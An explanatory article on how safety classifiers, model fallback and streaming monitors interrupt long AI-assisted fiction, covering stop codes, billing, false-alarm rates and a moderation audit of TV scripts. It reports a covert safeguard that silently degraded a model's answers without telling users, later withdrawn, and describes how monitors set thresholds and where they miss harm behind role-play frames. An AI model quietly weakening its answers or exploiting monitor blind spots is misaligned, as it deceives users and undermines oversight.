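Suppose a novelist uses a writing app built on Claude Fable 5.1. The 100,000-token conversation already contains eleven chapters of Marta's story. The novelist asks for chapter twelve, in which a toxicologist tells Marta what was in the brown bottles. Fable writes 1,200 tokens, about 900 words, before the biology classifier halts it.

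### If no other model takes over

Apps that use Claude through Anthropic's developer interface, the API, get no second model unless the developer asks for one. The 900 words stay in the response, but Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* tells developers to treat them as incomplete and discard them. The writer loses them only if the app follows this advice, which makes sense for a program that expects a finished table or working code, but less so for fiction, where the 900 words may be good and the writer could finish the scene.

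The conversation is harder to rescue. Anthropic tells developers to remove or rephrase the turn that caused the halt, or to clear the whole history, and warns that the refusals will otherwise continue. Bricken and colleagues explain that the refused content is still in the history. The app sends the earlier conversation with each new request, so the classifier processes the passage about the toxicologist again when the writer asks for chapter thirteen.

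Anthropic's sample code takes the drastic option of replacing the list of messages with an empty one. If a developer copied this code into a writing app, the model would no longer receive the novelist's earlier chapters and would have no information about Marta, even though the chapters might still be on the screen.

Removing only the last turn keeps the other eleven chapters, but it works only if that turn alone caused the halt. If the classifier was also reacting to a poisoning in chapter three, the writer has to change that chapter too. If they delete the chapter, they have to tell the model again who died, because that information is no longer in the conversation.

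According to the 2025 version of the same guide, Anthropic sent no message with a halt and left the developer to write one. The response now usually names a subject area, such as biology, so an app can give the writer a rough reason for the halt.

### If a second model continues

With fallback, another model takes over the request. The developer can let Anthropic choose that model by subject, or name up to three models to try in order. For biology requests to Fable 5.1, Anthropic currently uses Claude Opus 5.

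If the app streams the chapter, Fable's 900 words stay and Opus continues from where they end. "Nothing streamed is ever discarded", Bricken and colleagues write. If the app requested the chapter in one piece, Anthropic discards Fable's text and Opus writes the chapter from the beginning without seeing it.

| Setup | Fable's 900 words | The rest of the chapter |
|---|---|---|
| No fallback | Stay in the response, with advice to discard them | Nobody writes it |
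| Fallback, streaming | Stay in the chapter | Opus continues from them |
| Fallback, not streaming | Dropped | Opus writes the whole chapter |

In both fallback setups, Opus receives the original request, including the earlier chapters. With streaming, it also receives the text of Fable's unfinished chapter, but not Fable's thinking (the working notes a model can write before it answers) or its unfinished calls to tools such as web search.

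This could matter for a plot. Suppose Fable's thinking included a plan for the toxicologist to be lying and for Marta to find out on the last page. If the first 900 words contain no hint of this, Opus may write a reasonable second half in which the toxicologist is honest. Fable's thinking from earlier chapters won't help either, because Opus can't read it and the API drops it. A writer who keeps an outline in the conversation loses less, because the outline is ordinary text that Opus can read.

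Fallback can also fail. If Opus is overloaded, the app gets the original refusal. Opus also has its own classifiers, and if every model on the list declines, the app gets the last refusal.

Anthropic blocks requests for a model's internal reasoning, because a rival could use the reasoning to train its own model, and it recommends no fallback for this kind of halt. Its examples include prompts that ask for a scratchpad section before the answer, or for the model's private notes. A writing app could cause this halt by accident, since some writing prompts ask a model to think a scene through on the page before it starts the prose. Anthropic tells developers to change such a prompt instead of retrying it, and suggests asking for a short explanation. A plot outline is presumably fine, since it is part of the work and not a record of the model's reasoning.

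On some cloud services, the app has to make the second attempt itself. AWS's *Fallback credit for refused requests (beta)* describes two ways to do this on Amazon Bedrock. The app can send the same request to another model, which starts the chapter over, or it can include the unfinished text so that the other model continues it. Bricken and colleagues say that developers can't normally make Opus 4.8 continue a half-written answer, but that Anthropic makes an exception after a halt.

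The exception comes with a credit that makes the retry cheaper but expires after five minutes, according to Anthropic's *Fallback credit*. The limit will rarely affect an app that retries automatically. But if the app first asks the writer what to do, and the writer takes ten minutes to decide, the second model will probably have to start the chapter over at full price.

### Which model writes the next chapter

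After a fallback, later requests in the same conversation can go straight to Opus for about an hour, without going to Fable first, which Anthropic calls sticky routing. This saves the developer from paying for an attempt that the classifier would predictably stop again, because the toxicologist is still in the conversation history. The drawback for the novelist is that Opus also writes chapter thirteen, even if that chapter only describes a picnic.

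To recognise the conversation, Anthropic stores a hash, a fingerprint computed from the text so far, and the name of the model that took over. It doesn't store the text itself for this purpose. If the writer revises the toxicologist scene, the hash should no longer match, and the next request would presumably go to Fable again.

Anthropic doesn't guarantee the routing and tells developers to expect the original model to come back at any time. So a writer who returns the next morning may get Fable for chapter fourteen, or another halt followed by Opus.

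When Opus takes over mid-chapter, a marker in the response shows where the change happened. A chapter that goes straight to Opus has no marker, because no model declined it, so the switch shows only in the model name in the response's technical data. *Fallbacks*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, explains that the institute built its testing software to record these cases so that researchers know which model produced each answer. A writing app needs a similar record to tell its users about the switch.

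### Who pays for the half chapter

When Fable is halted mid-chapter, Anthropic charges the developer for the 100,000 tokens Fable read and the 1,200 it wrote, at Fable's normal rates. It also charges for Opus's work, at Opus's rates. The same charges apply when the app isn't streaming, so the developer then pays for 900 words that nobody sees.

Switching models would cost much more without the credit. Anthropic can store a processed copy of a long conversation, called a cache, so that the model doesn't have to reprocess it for each request. But each model needs its own copy. According to Bricken and colleagues, storing a token costs 1.25 or 2 times the normal input price, depending on how long the copy lasts, and rereading a stored token costs a tenth of the normal price. At the lower storage rate, giving Opus the conversation for the first time would cost the same as 125,000 input tokens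 at the normal price. With the credit, it costs the same as 10,000, provided Fable had already stored the whole conversation.

The billing rules are stricter for requests that the classifier blocks before the model writes anything. In June 2026, Bricken and colleagues told developers that these requests were free. By September, Anthropic was charging for them if they concerned biology, the development of large AI models, or the extraction of a model's reasoning. The company wants to make large-scale attempts to get around the safeguards more expensive. It chose these three areas because their false-positive rates are low.

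If the biology classifier wrongly blocks chapter twelve before Fable writes any of it, the developer pays for Fable to read the previous eleven chapters. Cybersecurity blocks at that point are still free.

### In the Claude app

Anthropic turns fallback on by default in Claude's own apps. It says a Fable user sees a notice that the model has switched and a label naming the model that wrote the answer. Anthropic says fallback runs the blocked request again on an Opus model, but doesn't explain what happens to half a chapter already on the screen. The app may continue the text, as streaming fallback does in the API, or start a new answer.

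The model menu then stays on Opus for the rest of the conversation, with no one-hour limit. The writer can switch back to Fable, but may trigger another fallback while the original request remains in the conversation. According to Anthropic, editing the previous message before retrying often helps.

Writers can also turn off automatic switching in the settings. A flagged request then pauses the conversation, and the writer can edit the message and try Fable again, or send it unchanged to a weaker model. This is probably the better setting for a novel because, although it interrupts the work, the writer decides whether another model should continue the book.

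According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the newer Opus 5.5 passes some questions about toxins and viruses to Opus 5, which doesn't switch models for biology questions at all. Someone writing a poisoning mystery could therefore avoid that switch by starting with Opus 5. Opus 5 still has biology safeguards, similar to those of Opus 4.8, and the conversation can still switch to Opus 4.8 for a hacking scene.

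The checks also cover files, search results, Claude's memory and connected services such as an online document folder. If a novelist uploads a manuscript with notes on historical poisons and asks for a wedding scene, the notes could trigger a fallback. Rewording the request wouldn't help, because the notes would still be there.

Some triggers are even harder to find. If the writer asks how a pharmacy in 1930 labelled its bottles, Claude may search the web and read a page about arsenic that the writer never opens. Claude's memory could also bring in a detail from an earlier conversation. The writer sees that the model has switched but may not know which source caused the switch. Anthropic asks users to report blocks that seem unrelated to the listed subjects.

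### A novel with two authors

The consequences for a novel are inferred from this design, because Anthropic's documentation contains no tests of how a chapter reads when one model starts it and another finishes it.

The voice may change mid-scene. Fable might write Marta in short, dry sentences, while Opus might give her longer ones or make her more talkative. But Opus has eleven chapters and 900 words of the current one to imitate, and language models are good at continuing a style. A change in the plot, as with the lying toxicologist, could be a bigger risk than a change in voice.

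*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 switched to Opus 4.8 in the middle of tasks in Agents' Last Exam. Another tester, Artificial Analysis, counted the fallback answers in Fable's results, so the scores it published for Fable measure a mixture of two models. A novelist who judges Fable by a chapter that Opus finished is also judging a mixture of the two.

Later scenes may also come from a model that is weaker in some respects. Anthropic sends biology requests to Opus 5 because it is less capable in biology than Fable. That could make the toxicologist less convincing, but it is little evidence of how well Opus writes an argument between sisters. Kate, who reviews models for the writing-software company Novelcrafter, found Fable remarkably good at planning and analysing stories but far too expensive to recommend as a writing partner. Her review gives one person's impressions of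 separate models and doesn't test a switch between them. If she is right, a novelist may miss Fable more when working out the plot than when writing the prose.

Removing text from the conversation probably does more damage than changing models, because the original model can't keep the facts straight if the writer has had to remove the chapter where they appear, while a second model that receives all eleven chapters can.

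### What OpenAI does after a block

OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes how the company also rerouted suspicious requests from GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model released in February 2026, to the older, weaker GPT-5.2. Developers could see the switch in their logs and in a notice in the programming tool. OpenAI acknowledged that it might sometimes reroute harmless requests, including some unrelated to security. Some of these checks applied to a whole account, and users could regain access to the stronger model by joining a programme that verifies their identity.

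ChatGPT has switched models over topics that are more common in fiction. Willison (2025) quotes a statement by Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, about a test in which sensitive or emotional topics could move a conversation to another model. In principle, a scene about a widow's grief might trigger the switch. The system chose a model for each message separately, and the switch was temporary, whereas the Claude app stays on the second model until the user switches back. Turley doesn't mention stopping an answer that another model has already begun.

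While an extra safety check was running on a GPT-5.6 answer, OpenAI let the user wait or retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster but less capable model. OpenAI promised that this control would not switch models without telling the user. If the answer failed the check, the user saw the message "This content can't be shown".

If an account sent many risky-looking requests about biology or cybersecurity, OpenAI could temporarily check every request from that account, whatever its subject. A novelist who had spent an afternoon researching poisons might then have waited longer for a love scene, even in a new conversation. Anthropic's sticky routing applies only to one conversation. OpenAI left both Luna and the account-wide checks out of a later version of the page, so these details may have changed.

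How much text developers receive from OpenAI's models after a halt can depend on the subject. If a user's requests suggest a policy violation, OpenAI may check a streamed answer before releasing it. If the answer fails the check, no text appears, so there is no half chapter to save or continue. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, an error can instead arrive midway through a streamed answer, but only for organisations whose data OpenAI has agreed not to keep. The app then has the beginning of an answer, and OpenAI doesn't describe a second model that would finish it.

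GPT-6 Astra has another monitor, which watches for unauthorized actions by AI agents (models that carry out a task over many steps). According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), when this monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, the user may be able to review the action before continuing. In the API, the task stops. A poisoning scene shouldn't set off this monitor, but OpenAI warns that its checks can interrupt long-running tasks, even ones that don't seem related to security, so they might interrupt an agent revising a whole manuscript.

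OpenAI tells users to compare the monitor's findings with what they asked the agent to do. If the agent's actions were safe and OpenAI offers the option, users can let the agent continue. When a classifier stops a chapter in the Claude app, a novelist can edit the request or move it to another model, but can't tell Fable to continue.

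## How to tell an external cutoff from the model's own refusal

When a developer's program requests an answer from a model, the provider sends back a short code for why the answer ended. This code is the best evidence of what ended it. Anthropic calls it the stop reason, and Anthropic tells developers to expect three kinds of refusal:

- A classifier stops the answer, and the stop reason is "refusal".
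- The input fails a validation or copyright check, and the program gets an error, numbered 400, instead of an answer.
- Claude declines in its own words, and the refusal arrives as ordinary text.

Suppose a writing app asks for the scene in which Marta poisons her brother's killer, and Claude replies that it would rather leave out the dose. The server treats this reply as a finished answer, so the stop reason should be "end_turn", the same as for a complete chapter. An app that checks only the stop reason won't detect that Claude declined anything.

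Developers who monitor only errors will miss a classifier's stop too, because the server sends it as a successful response. The code can come with a subject label. One label, "general_harms", covers parts of Anthropic's usage policy that have no label of their own, and would presumably apply to a violent or sexual scene. Sometimes there is no label, and the developer learns only that a classifier intervened.

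### The code named "refusal"

The code "refusal" means that a classifier intervened, although its name suggests that Claude refused. A summary table in Anthropic's own documentation explains the code as "Claude declined to respond", and only a later passage mentions that safety classifiers return it. Docs.rs' *StopReason*, the reference page for a programming library, explains it as "The model refused to answer." Strands Agents, a toolkit for building AI agents, correctly describes it as an intervention by a streaming classifier.

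Anthropic's code "refusal" means that a filter intervened, but OpenAI uses the word for the model's own refusal. In OpenAI's *Chat*, a reference page for developers, a field named "refusal" holds a message in which the model declines, and the code "content_filter" means that a filter removed something. UK AISI's testing software avoids the confusion by changing Anthropic's "refusal" to "content_filter".

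The difference matters to anyone who counts refusals. Suppose a researcher asks Claude for 1,000 murder scenes, and 5 come back with the code "refusal" while Claude declines another 40 in words. Counting only the codes gives a refusal rate of 0.5%, all from the classifier, and misses the 4% that Claude itself declined.

### Codes at other companies

The table lists the equivalent codes at other companies, including those in AWS's *MessageStopEvent* and Google's *FinishReason*. OpenAI has two rows because it offers developers two interfaces. The third column is partly inferred, since not every company specifies which code comes with a refusal the model writes.

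| Interface | A filter ended the answer | The model finished, or declined in words | Length limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | refusal | end_turn | max_tokens, model_context_window_exceeded |
| OpenAI, Chat Completions | content_filter | stop | length |
| OpenAI, Responses | incomplete, reason content_filter | completed | incomplete, reason max_output_tokens |
| Azure OpenAI | content_filter | stop | length |
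| Amazon Bedrock | guardrail_intervened, content_filtered | end_turn | max_tokens, model_context_window_exceeded |
| Google Gemini (generateContent) | SAFETY, PROHIBITED_CONTENT, BLOCKLIST, SPII, RECITATION, MODEL_ARMOR | STOP | MAX_TOKENS |

A filter can also reject a prompt before the model writes anything. In that case, Anthropic still returns the code "refusal", but with no text. Microsoft returns error 400, and Google returns a separate "block reason" and no text.

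Google's codes are the most detailed. RECITATION means the answer may violate copyright, and BLOCKLIST means it contains a forbidden term. A chapter in which a character recites a published poem could therefore end with RECITATION, a code unrelated to violence or sex.

A developer can also look up the scores behind a block. In a sample from Google's *Safety and content filters*, the developer sets every filter to its strictest level, tells Gemini to be as mean as possible, and asks for five disrespectful things to say to the universe after stubbing a toe. The filter blocks the answer for harassment, with a probability score of about 0.72, and scores the other three categories close to 0. In another sample, which uses a different Gemini model, the same request goes through with a harassment score below 0.001. That model may have written a milder list.

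For Gemini 2.5 Flash and later models, these adjustable filters are off by default, so the code SAFETY probably means the app's developer turned one on. When a filter blocks an answer, Google empties the field that holds the text. This would fit the AI Studio reports of whole answers disappearing, though Google describes it for its cloud service, not AI Studio.

An external stop can also arrive as an error. OpenAI uses the error code "cyber_policy" for its cybersecurity checks. Its monitor for AI agents uses "misalignment_policy_violation", and OpenAI warns that errors can come after the app has received text. An overloaded server also sends errors, so a developer has to check which error the app received.

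### When the code isn't enough

After a fallback to another model, the stop reason can be the same as for a normal answer. In a sample response from Anthropic, a classifier stops Fable 5, Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the stop reason is "end_turn". To find out that a classifier stopped the first model, a developer has to look for the fallback marker.

The code may also be wrong. *Why does the chat completion API response stop early* (Eley, 2024) describes GPT-4 answers on Azure that broke off early but carried the code "stop". This happened only with the asynchronous filter, which shows text before checking it; answers were complete with the default filter. This is one developer's report and may describe a bug, but it suggests that "stop" doesn't always mean the model had finished.

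A blank answer is weak evidence of a filter. In the forum post *Responses API* (2026), a developer reports that some OpenAI models used their whole token limit on reasoning and returned no visible text. The stop code was the one for a length limit. Claude sometimes returns an empty answer, typically after using a tool, with the stop code "end_turn", which marks a normal finish.

### What a chat user can see

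People who use a chat app usually don't get these codes, so they have to judge by what is on the screen. Some of the signs show that the model didn't end the answer, but don't show that a filter did.

The strongest sign of an external cutoff is text that disappears after the user has seen it. A language model can only add tokens to its answer, so if a paragraph vanishes, the app or the server removed it. This can also happen because of a fault, such as when an app loses its connection and reloads the conversation from a server that never saved the unfinished answer. A fault is much less likely if a stock sentence replaces the text, as happened in Bing Chat and DeepSeek's app.

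A stock notice outside the message, such as a banner or a box, is nearly as good evidence of an external cutoff. The model writes only the message, so the notice comes from the app. But it may be about a usage limit or a network problem, or come from a monitor that has nothing to do with the story. According to OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?*, the Astra monitor for AI agents can pause a chat over a destructive change. A novelist could get this notice because an agent tidying a folder of old drafts was about to delete a chapter. On a phone, OpenAI may end the chat without a detailed explanation.

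A notice that the model has changed is good evidence, at least in the Claude app, that a classifier acted at some point, but weaker evidence that it acted on the answer on the screen. The app stays on the second model after a fallback, so the model's name above chapter thirteen may reflect a block in chapter twelve. The writer may also have switched models and forgotten.

A break in the middle of a word or sentence is more ambiguous. The model probably didn't choose to stop there, because models normally finish their sentences even when they refuse. But a length limit or a dropped connection leaves the same half sentence as a filter. If sentences average 15 words, a cutoff at a random word would fall at the end of a sentence only about once in 15 times. So if an answer ends with a complete sentence, the model probably finished it, unless the service uses a monitor that checks whole sentences.

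A first-person explanation that mentions details of the story is good evidence that the model itself refused. Companies write their stock messages in advance, so those messages can't mention story details such as Marta or the brown bottles. However, a classifier may have stopped one model before a second model took over and declined. An apology without any details is much weaker evidence of a model refusal, because companies write stock messages in the first person too, including one from Bing that began with "I am sorry".

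### Three endings of the same scene

Suppose a writer asks a chat app for a 2,000-word scene in which Marta hands her brother's killer a poisoned glass.

In the first version, the text stops after 700 words, at "She turned the glass until the light caught the". It stays on the screen, and no notice appears. The model almost certainly didn't refuse, but the cause could be a length limit, a lost connection or a filter. Reloading the page may help, because the server may have saved more of the scene than the app received.

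The writer can also ask for a 2,000-word scene about a picnic. If that also stops after about 700 words, the app probably has a length limit. If the picnic scene is complete, a filter is more likely, though the connection may have dropped during the poisoning scene. Retrying the poisoning scene may not settle the question, because the model will write it differently and the filter may let the new version through. The cutoff is external, but its cause is unknown.

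In the second version, the scene breaks off as Marta opens the cabinet, and a new paragraph begins: "I'm sorry, but I'd rather not describe how Marta measures the dose. I can pick up the story when he lifts the glass." The earlier text is still there. This is a model refusal, because the apology mentions Marta and offers a way to continue the plot. If the 700 words had vanished and the screen showed only "Sorry, I can't help with that", it would be a retraction.

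A short, general apology below text that stays on the screen is hard to attribute, because either the model or the app could have put it there. If the writer tries again and gets a differently worded apology, the model probably wrote both, because an app's stock message doesn't usually change. Getting the same wording twice is weaker evidence that the app wrote it, because models also learn set phrases.

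In the third version, the scene ends properly but too early. After 600 words Marta puts the glass down, the man leaves, and she feels strangely at peace. A classifier can't write an ending, so a model wrote this one. It is harder to tell whether the model was avoiding the murder. Its training may have steered it away from the poisoning, which would amount to a refusal, but models also write less than people ask for when there is nothing to avoid.

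If the picnic scene also ends after 600 words, the model is probably just writing short scenes. If the picnic runs to 2,000 words while dark scenes repeatedly end in an early reconciliation, avoidance is the better explanation. From only one scene, the writer can conclude that the model ended it but not why.

### Asking the chatbot why it stopped

A chatbot's explanation of why its answer was cut off is weak evidence, because the filter is a separate program and the model may have no record of what the filter did. Google says its filters don't give the model any feedback when they block an answer.

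When the writer asks "Why did you stop?", the app sends the model the conversation so far. This may contain half a chapter, an empty answer or a stock sentence, with nothing to show that a classifier intervened. The model still has to reply, and the wording of the question implies that it stopped by itself. It may therefore apologize and give a reason, such as that the scene was becoming too violent. It could give the same reply if the writer's internet connection had dropped.

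The model's reply about why an answer stopped is more useful in some cases. If the app adds a note about the block to the conversation, the model can repeat that information. If the model wrote a refusal itself, the refusal is in the conversation and the model can refer to it. But its explanation of why it refused is newly written text and may not match the actual cause.

This argument is based on how the services work, not on tests with blocked answers. A writer can test a chatbot's explanations by pressing the stop button halfway through the picnic scene and asking why it stopped. If it says the picnic broke a content rule, the writer has little reason to believe its explanations of other cutoffs. A correct answer would show less, because the app may have told the model that the user interrupted it.

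### Answers weakened without any sign

A provider can also interfere with an answer without leaving a sign. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 with such a safeguard. The company described it in one paragraph of the model's 319-page system card, a document about the model's safety. When the safeguard detected a request about advanced AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models, Fable still answered, but Anthropic used "interventions to limit Claude's effectiveness" without telling the user. Fable's biology and cybersecurity filters, by contrast, showed a notice when they moved a request to another model.

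Suppose an engineer asked how to spread the training of a large model over thousands of chips. A visible safeguard would have shown a notice, and the engineer could have looked for help elsewhere. With the hidden safeguard, the engineer would have received a worse answer that looked reasonable, and might have spent a week building on it. The answer would not have broken off or included a notice, and it would presumably have had a normal stop code.

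Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Its terms restrict the use of its models to develop competing ones, and it argued that enforcing this through safeguards avoided helping "the actors most willing to violate these terms". Hiding the safeguard probably made it harder to get around, since people are less likely to look for a way past something they haven't noticed. But it also gave people whose requests the classifier flagged by mistake no reason to complain or to check the answer more carefully.

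Within hours of the release, researchers and developers objected, including AI safety experts who usually agree with Anthropic. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology, called the policy "secret sabotage". Anthropic then told Fortune that it would make the safeguard visible, and a spokesperson apologised, saying, "We made the wrong tradeoff". Developers now get the code "refusal" with the label "frontier_llm" when this classifier stops a request.

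Fable's hidden safeguard was about AI development, so it would hardly have affected a novel. If a similar safeguard applied to fiction, a novelist couldn't recognise it from a single flat scene, because models also write flat scenes for ordinary reasons. Even professional testers can miss a block that comes with a code. UK AISI warns that a task the classifier has blocked typically scores zero, which looks the same as a real failure unless the tester checks the code. Fable's safeguard gave testers no code to check, and the critics knew about it because Anthropic had described it in the system card.

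## False alarms in long fiction

Suppose a novelist writes an 80,000-word book with a chatbot in pieces of about 400 words. That takes 200 exchanges, and a false alarm in any one of them interrupts the book. If every exchange has the same chance p of a false alarm, and one exchange doesn't affect the next, the chance of at least one false alarm in n exchanges is

1 − (1 − p)^n

The chance that all n exchanges go through is (1 − p)^n. The table uses two of Anthropic's published rates as p: 0.05% for the January 2026 system and 0.38% for the 2025 filter for chemical weapons.

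| Exchanges | At 0.05% | At 0.38% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05% | 0.38% |
| 20 | 1.0% | 7.3% |
| 200 | 9.5% | 53% |
| 1,000 | 39% | 98% |

At a false-alarm rate of 0.38% per exchange, a novel written over 200 exchanges has slightly more than a 50% chance of at least one false alarm. At 0.05%, the chance reaches 50% only after nearly 1,400 exchanges.

This is only an illustration, because neither rate measures the chance that a novelist's harmless request sets off the filter. The 0.05% from Cunningham and colleagues includes correct flags, and the 0.38 percentage points that Sharma and colleagues measured may include them too. Both are averages over all kinds of traffic, most of which isn't fiction.

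The formula also assumes that false alarms fall at random, but they probably cluster in certain stories. At a rate of 0.05% per exchange, 100 novels of 200 exchanges each would produce about 10 false alarms. If these fall at random, they interrupt nine or ten different novels. If two thrillers about poison get five each, the other 98 novels get none. The average rate is 0.05% in both cases, but the rate for the two thrillers is 2.5%, which makes an interruption almost certain over 200 exchanges.

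The way people write fiction with chatbots should add to the clustering. Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026), in *AI Fiction in the Wild*, studied more than 500,000 English conversations from WildChat, the public collection of ChatGPT conversations that Anthropic used to set its thresholds. They found that a small number of very active users produce much of the fiction, and that some of them ask for versions of the same story for months. One user had more than 30 similar conversations about Meredith Lexington, a news editor who travels back to 1994 with a journalist who wants to solve a murder. If a filter flagged something in that premise, it would probably flag many of these conversations, and this one user would account for dozens of false alarms.

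### Longer answers give a monitor more chances

The false-alarm rate used in the table was measured on ordinary chatbot traffic, and it probably doesn't hold if the novelist asks for 4,000-word chapters instead of 400-word pieces. The book then takes only 20 exchanges, for which the table shows a much lower risk, but each answer is ten times as long.

A monitor that acts on the highest score so far can raise a false alarm at any step of a safe text, which is how *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) defines the risk. Every extra sentence adds steps. Suppose each 250-word page of harmless prose has an independent 0.2% chance of producing a score above the threshold:

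- one page: 0.2%
- a chapter of 16 pages: 3.2%
- a novel of 320 pages: 47%

The figure for the novel is the same whether the writer asks for pages or chapters, because the monitor scores 320 pages either way.

A developer can compensate by using long texts to set the threshold. To keep the risk of a false alarm at 0.2% for a whole chapter, the risk per page would have to fall to about 0.0125%. That requires a higher threshold, which would cause the monitor to miss more harmful answers, including short ones.

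Averaging the scores over the whole chapter would make a single odd sentence matter less, but a few lines of real instructions in a long chapter would then hardly change the average. Some kinds of average can also cause false alarms on long text. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a probe that used a softmax-weighted average and triggered too often on long inputs, and it proposes using the highest-scoring token instead. A maximum has more chances to cause a false alarm as a story grows, but it can still do better than some of the alternatives.

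Some monitors ignore isolated spikes by requiring several high scores in a row. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) rejects requiring a long run because that rule can't catch a harmful answer shorter than the run. Its monitor flags an answer after two fairly high scores in a row or one very high score, so a single very high score on page 15 is still enough to flag a harmless chapter.

Requiring several flagged tokens in a row before raising an alarm doesn't necessarily reduce false alarms in practice. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) compares alarms that need 1, 16 or 64 consecutive flagged tokens. Longer runs suppressed isolated flags on healthy answers, but the researchers then lowered the threshold until false alarms rose back to the 5% they had allowed. If a provider does the same, its monitor becomes more sensitive, but writers still get as many false alarms as before.

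*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) tests a monitor that checks answers sentence by sentence. At a low threshold, chosen to catch harmful answers early, the monitor interrupted 28.5% of the harmless ones. According to the paper, a service could choose a higher threshold, which would cause fewer false alarms but catch less harm. The answers tested weren't novels, so the 28.5% rate can't be used to predict how often a monitor would interrupt one.

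### Which stories are exposed

A filter for weapons or hacking should not flag a love scene, a divorce or a sword fight. But it may stop a thriller in which a chemist talks through a synthesis or a hacker explains how she got into a hospital's network, because the filter screens for accurate technical detail.

WildChat can be used to estimate roughly how often a narrow filter refuses fiction. Gupta and colleagues found that more than a third of its English conversations involve fiction, including original stories, role-play, fan fiction and erotica. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of their two earlier systems so that each refused 0.1% of WildChat. If a third of the conversations they tested involved fiction, each system refused at most about 0.3% of those, even if all its refusals were of fiction. That is somewhat reassuring for people who write the kinds of stories found in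 WildChat. But WildChat users lean towards fan fiction and erotica, which rarely need accurate technical details such as doses, so the rate for technical thrillers could be far higher.

A broad filter for violence, sex, harassment or self-harm covers subjects that ordinary novels can hardly avoid. Here is a fairly ordinary family novel:

- In chapter two, a husband hits his wife.
- In chapter five, classmates bully their son.
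- In chapter nine, the daughter spends the night with her boyfriend.
- In chapter fourteen, the son tries to kill himself.

Each chapter falls into a different category, but nobody could use any of the chapters to make a weapon. *FreoStream* (2026) lists excessive blocking of sensitive but harmless content as one of the two main limitations of existing streaming monitors.

### What a filter can miss in a story

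A filter has to use the surrounding text to identify who is speaking to whom, as with Viktor's threat to burn down a house. This is harder in a first-person novel with a cruel narrator, because no quotation marks separate the narrator's words from the author's.

A novel can also describe something without approving of it. A racist's speech at a village meeting may be refuted over the next 300 pages, but a filter that checks only the page with the speech detects just a well-written racist speech. If the filter also has the earlier chapters, they may contain enough evidence that the author disapproves of the speaker.

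A bigger problem for a streaming monitor is that the part of the story that makes a scene acceptable may not have been written yet, as with the aspirin in the glass. Suppose Marta tells her sister in chapter ten that she has poisoned the well, and in chapter twelve the sister finds out that Marta was lying to scare off a developer. A filter checking chapter ten as the model writes it can't take chapter twelve into account, and if it stops chapter ten, the model may never write chapter twelve. Checking the finished story would help, but checking only chapter ten, even once it was complete, would still miss the explanation.

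Developers have a reason to be wary of fiction as an excuse. *HaloGuard 2.0* covers test cases in which the harm comes after a role-play frame or a long harmless opening. Real instructions are no less usable when a fictional chemist gives them. Who is speaking and whether the author approves hardly matter for dangerous information, but they matter a great deal for insults, threats and violence, where most of the harm depends on whether the words are aimed at a real person. Ignoring the story is therefore a much smaller fault in a weapons filter than in a harassment filter.

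Some evidence suggests that streaming monitors react too much to vocabulary. *NExT-Guard* had people mark the first unsafe word in 300 answers and compared it with the point at which different monitors intervened. The streaming version of Qwen3Guard and the Streaming Content Monitor of Li and colleagues tended to intervene before anything unsafe had appeared. The paper suggests that they were responding to keywords, in which case they could also interrupt a harmless murder mystery. But these answers did turn unsafe, so the monitors may have picked up a fair warning sign. The test doesn't count false alarms in harmless stories.

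### Tests on television scripts and film plots

The most detailed measurements on stories come from tests of moderation services from 2023 and 2024. These services scored finished texts, and their makers have since changed or replaced them. In *Auditing GPT's Content Moderation Guardrails*, Mahomed, Crawford and colleagues (2024) tested text-moderation-006, a version of OpenAI's moderation service. They began because ChatGPT often refused to write scripts for existing television shows. Penn Engineering's *Censoring Creativity* gives the example of a *Game of Thrones* episode, for which ChatGPT showed a red warning instead of a script.

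The team collected up to three plot summaries for each of the 1,392 episodes in the first seasons of 100 popular shows. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to write a script from each summary, and found 81 real scripts online. They then ran every script through the moderation service.

| Scripts | Number | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 81 | 69.1% |
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 6,618 | 18.6% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 3,309 | 17.2% |

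The service flagged scripts mainly for violence. It flagged half of the real scripts rated TV-PG and 71% of those rated TV-14, although OpenAI allowed people to use ChatGPT from age 13.

A flag didn't always mean that ChatGPT would remove the text. In late 2023, Mahomed and colleagues saw ChatGPT finish an answer and then leave it alone, highlight it in orange with a warning, or hide it behind a red notice. The service's yes-or-no flag doesn't distinguish the orange warning from the red notice, so the 69.1% isn't the share of scripts that ChatGPT would have removed. Many of the flags were also correct under OpenAI's definition of violence, which includes depictions of it. They are false alarms only if the filter should allow what broadcasters allow, which is a reasonable standard for someone writing a television drama.

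The real scripts probably set off the filter more often partly because they were much longer. They averaged 11,728 words, while the prompt the team chose produced about 576 words per script in a trial run. If every 576 words had an independent 18.6% chance of being flagged, a script of average real length would have about a 98% chance. Length alone could therefore explain an even larger gap than the one the team found. But the real scripts also scored higher for sexual content, so GPT may have been toning the stories down. Because the service's results varied, the team also ran each real script through it 60 times and each of the others 20 times. If one flag in any run was enough, the extra runs gave the real scripts more chances to be flagged.

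In the audit, the service flagged only 18.6% of the GPT-3.5 scripts, but 46.6% of episodes and 96% of shows had at least one flagged script. If the flags had fallen at random, about 62% of episodes would have had one. The actual share was lower because the false alarms clustered. GPT-3.5 wrote two scripts from each summary, and the two usually got the same verdict.

The team also estimated how much each genre changed the chance of a flag for the GPT-3.5 scripts, with the age rating and the other genres held equal:

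| Genre | Change in the chance of a flag |
|---|---|
| Drama | +26 percentage points |
| Animation | +25 |
| Science fiction | +23 |
| Horror | +22 |
| Crime | +17 |
| Fantasy | +12 |
| Thriller | +9 |
| Romance | about 0 |
| Mystery | −8 |

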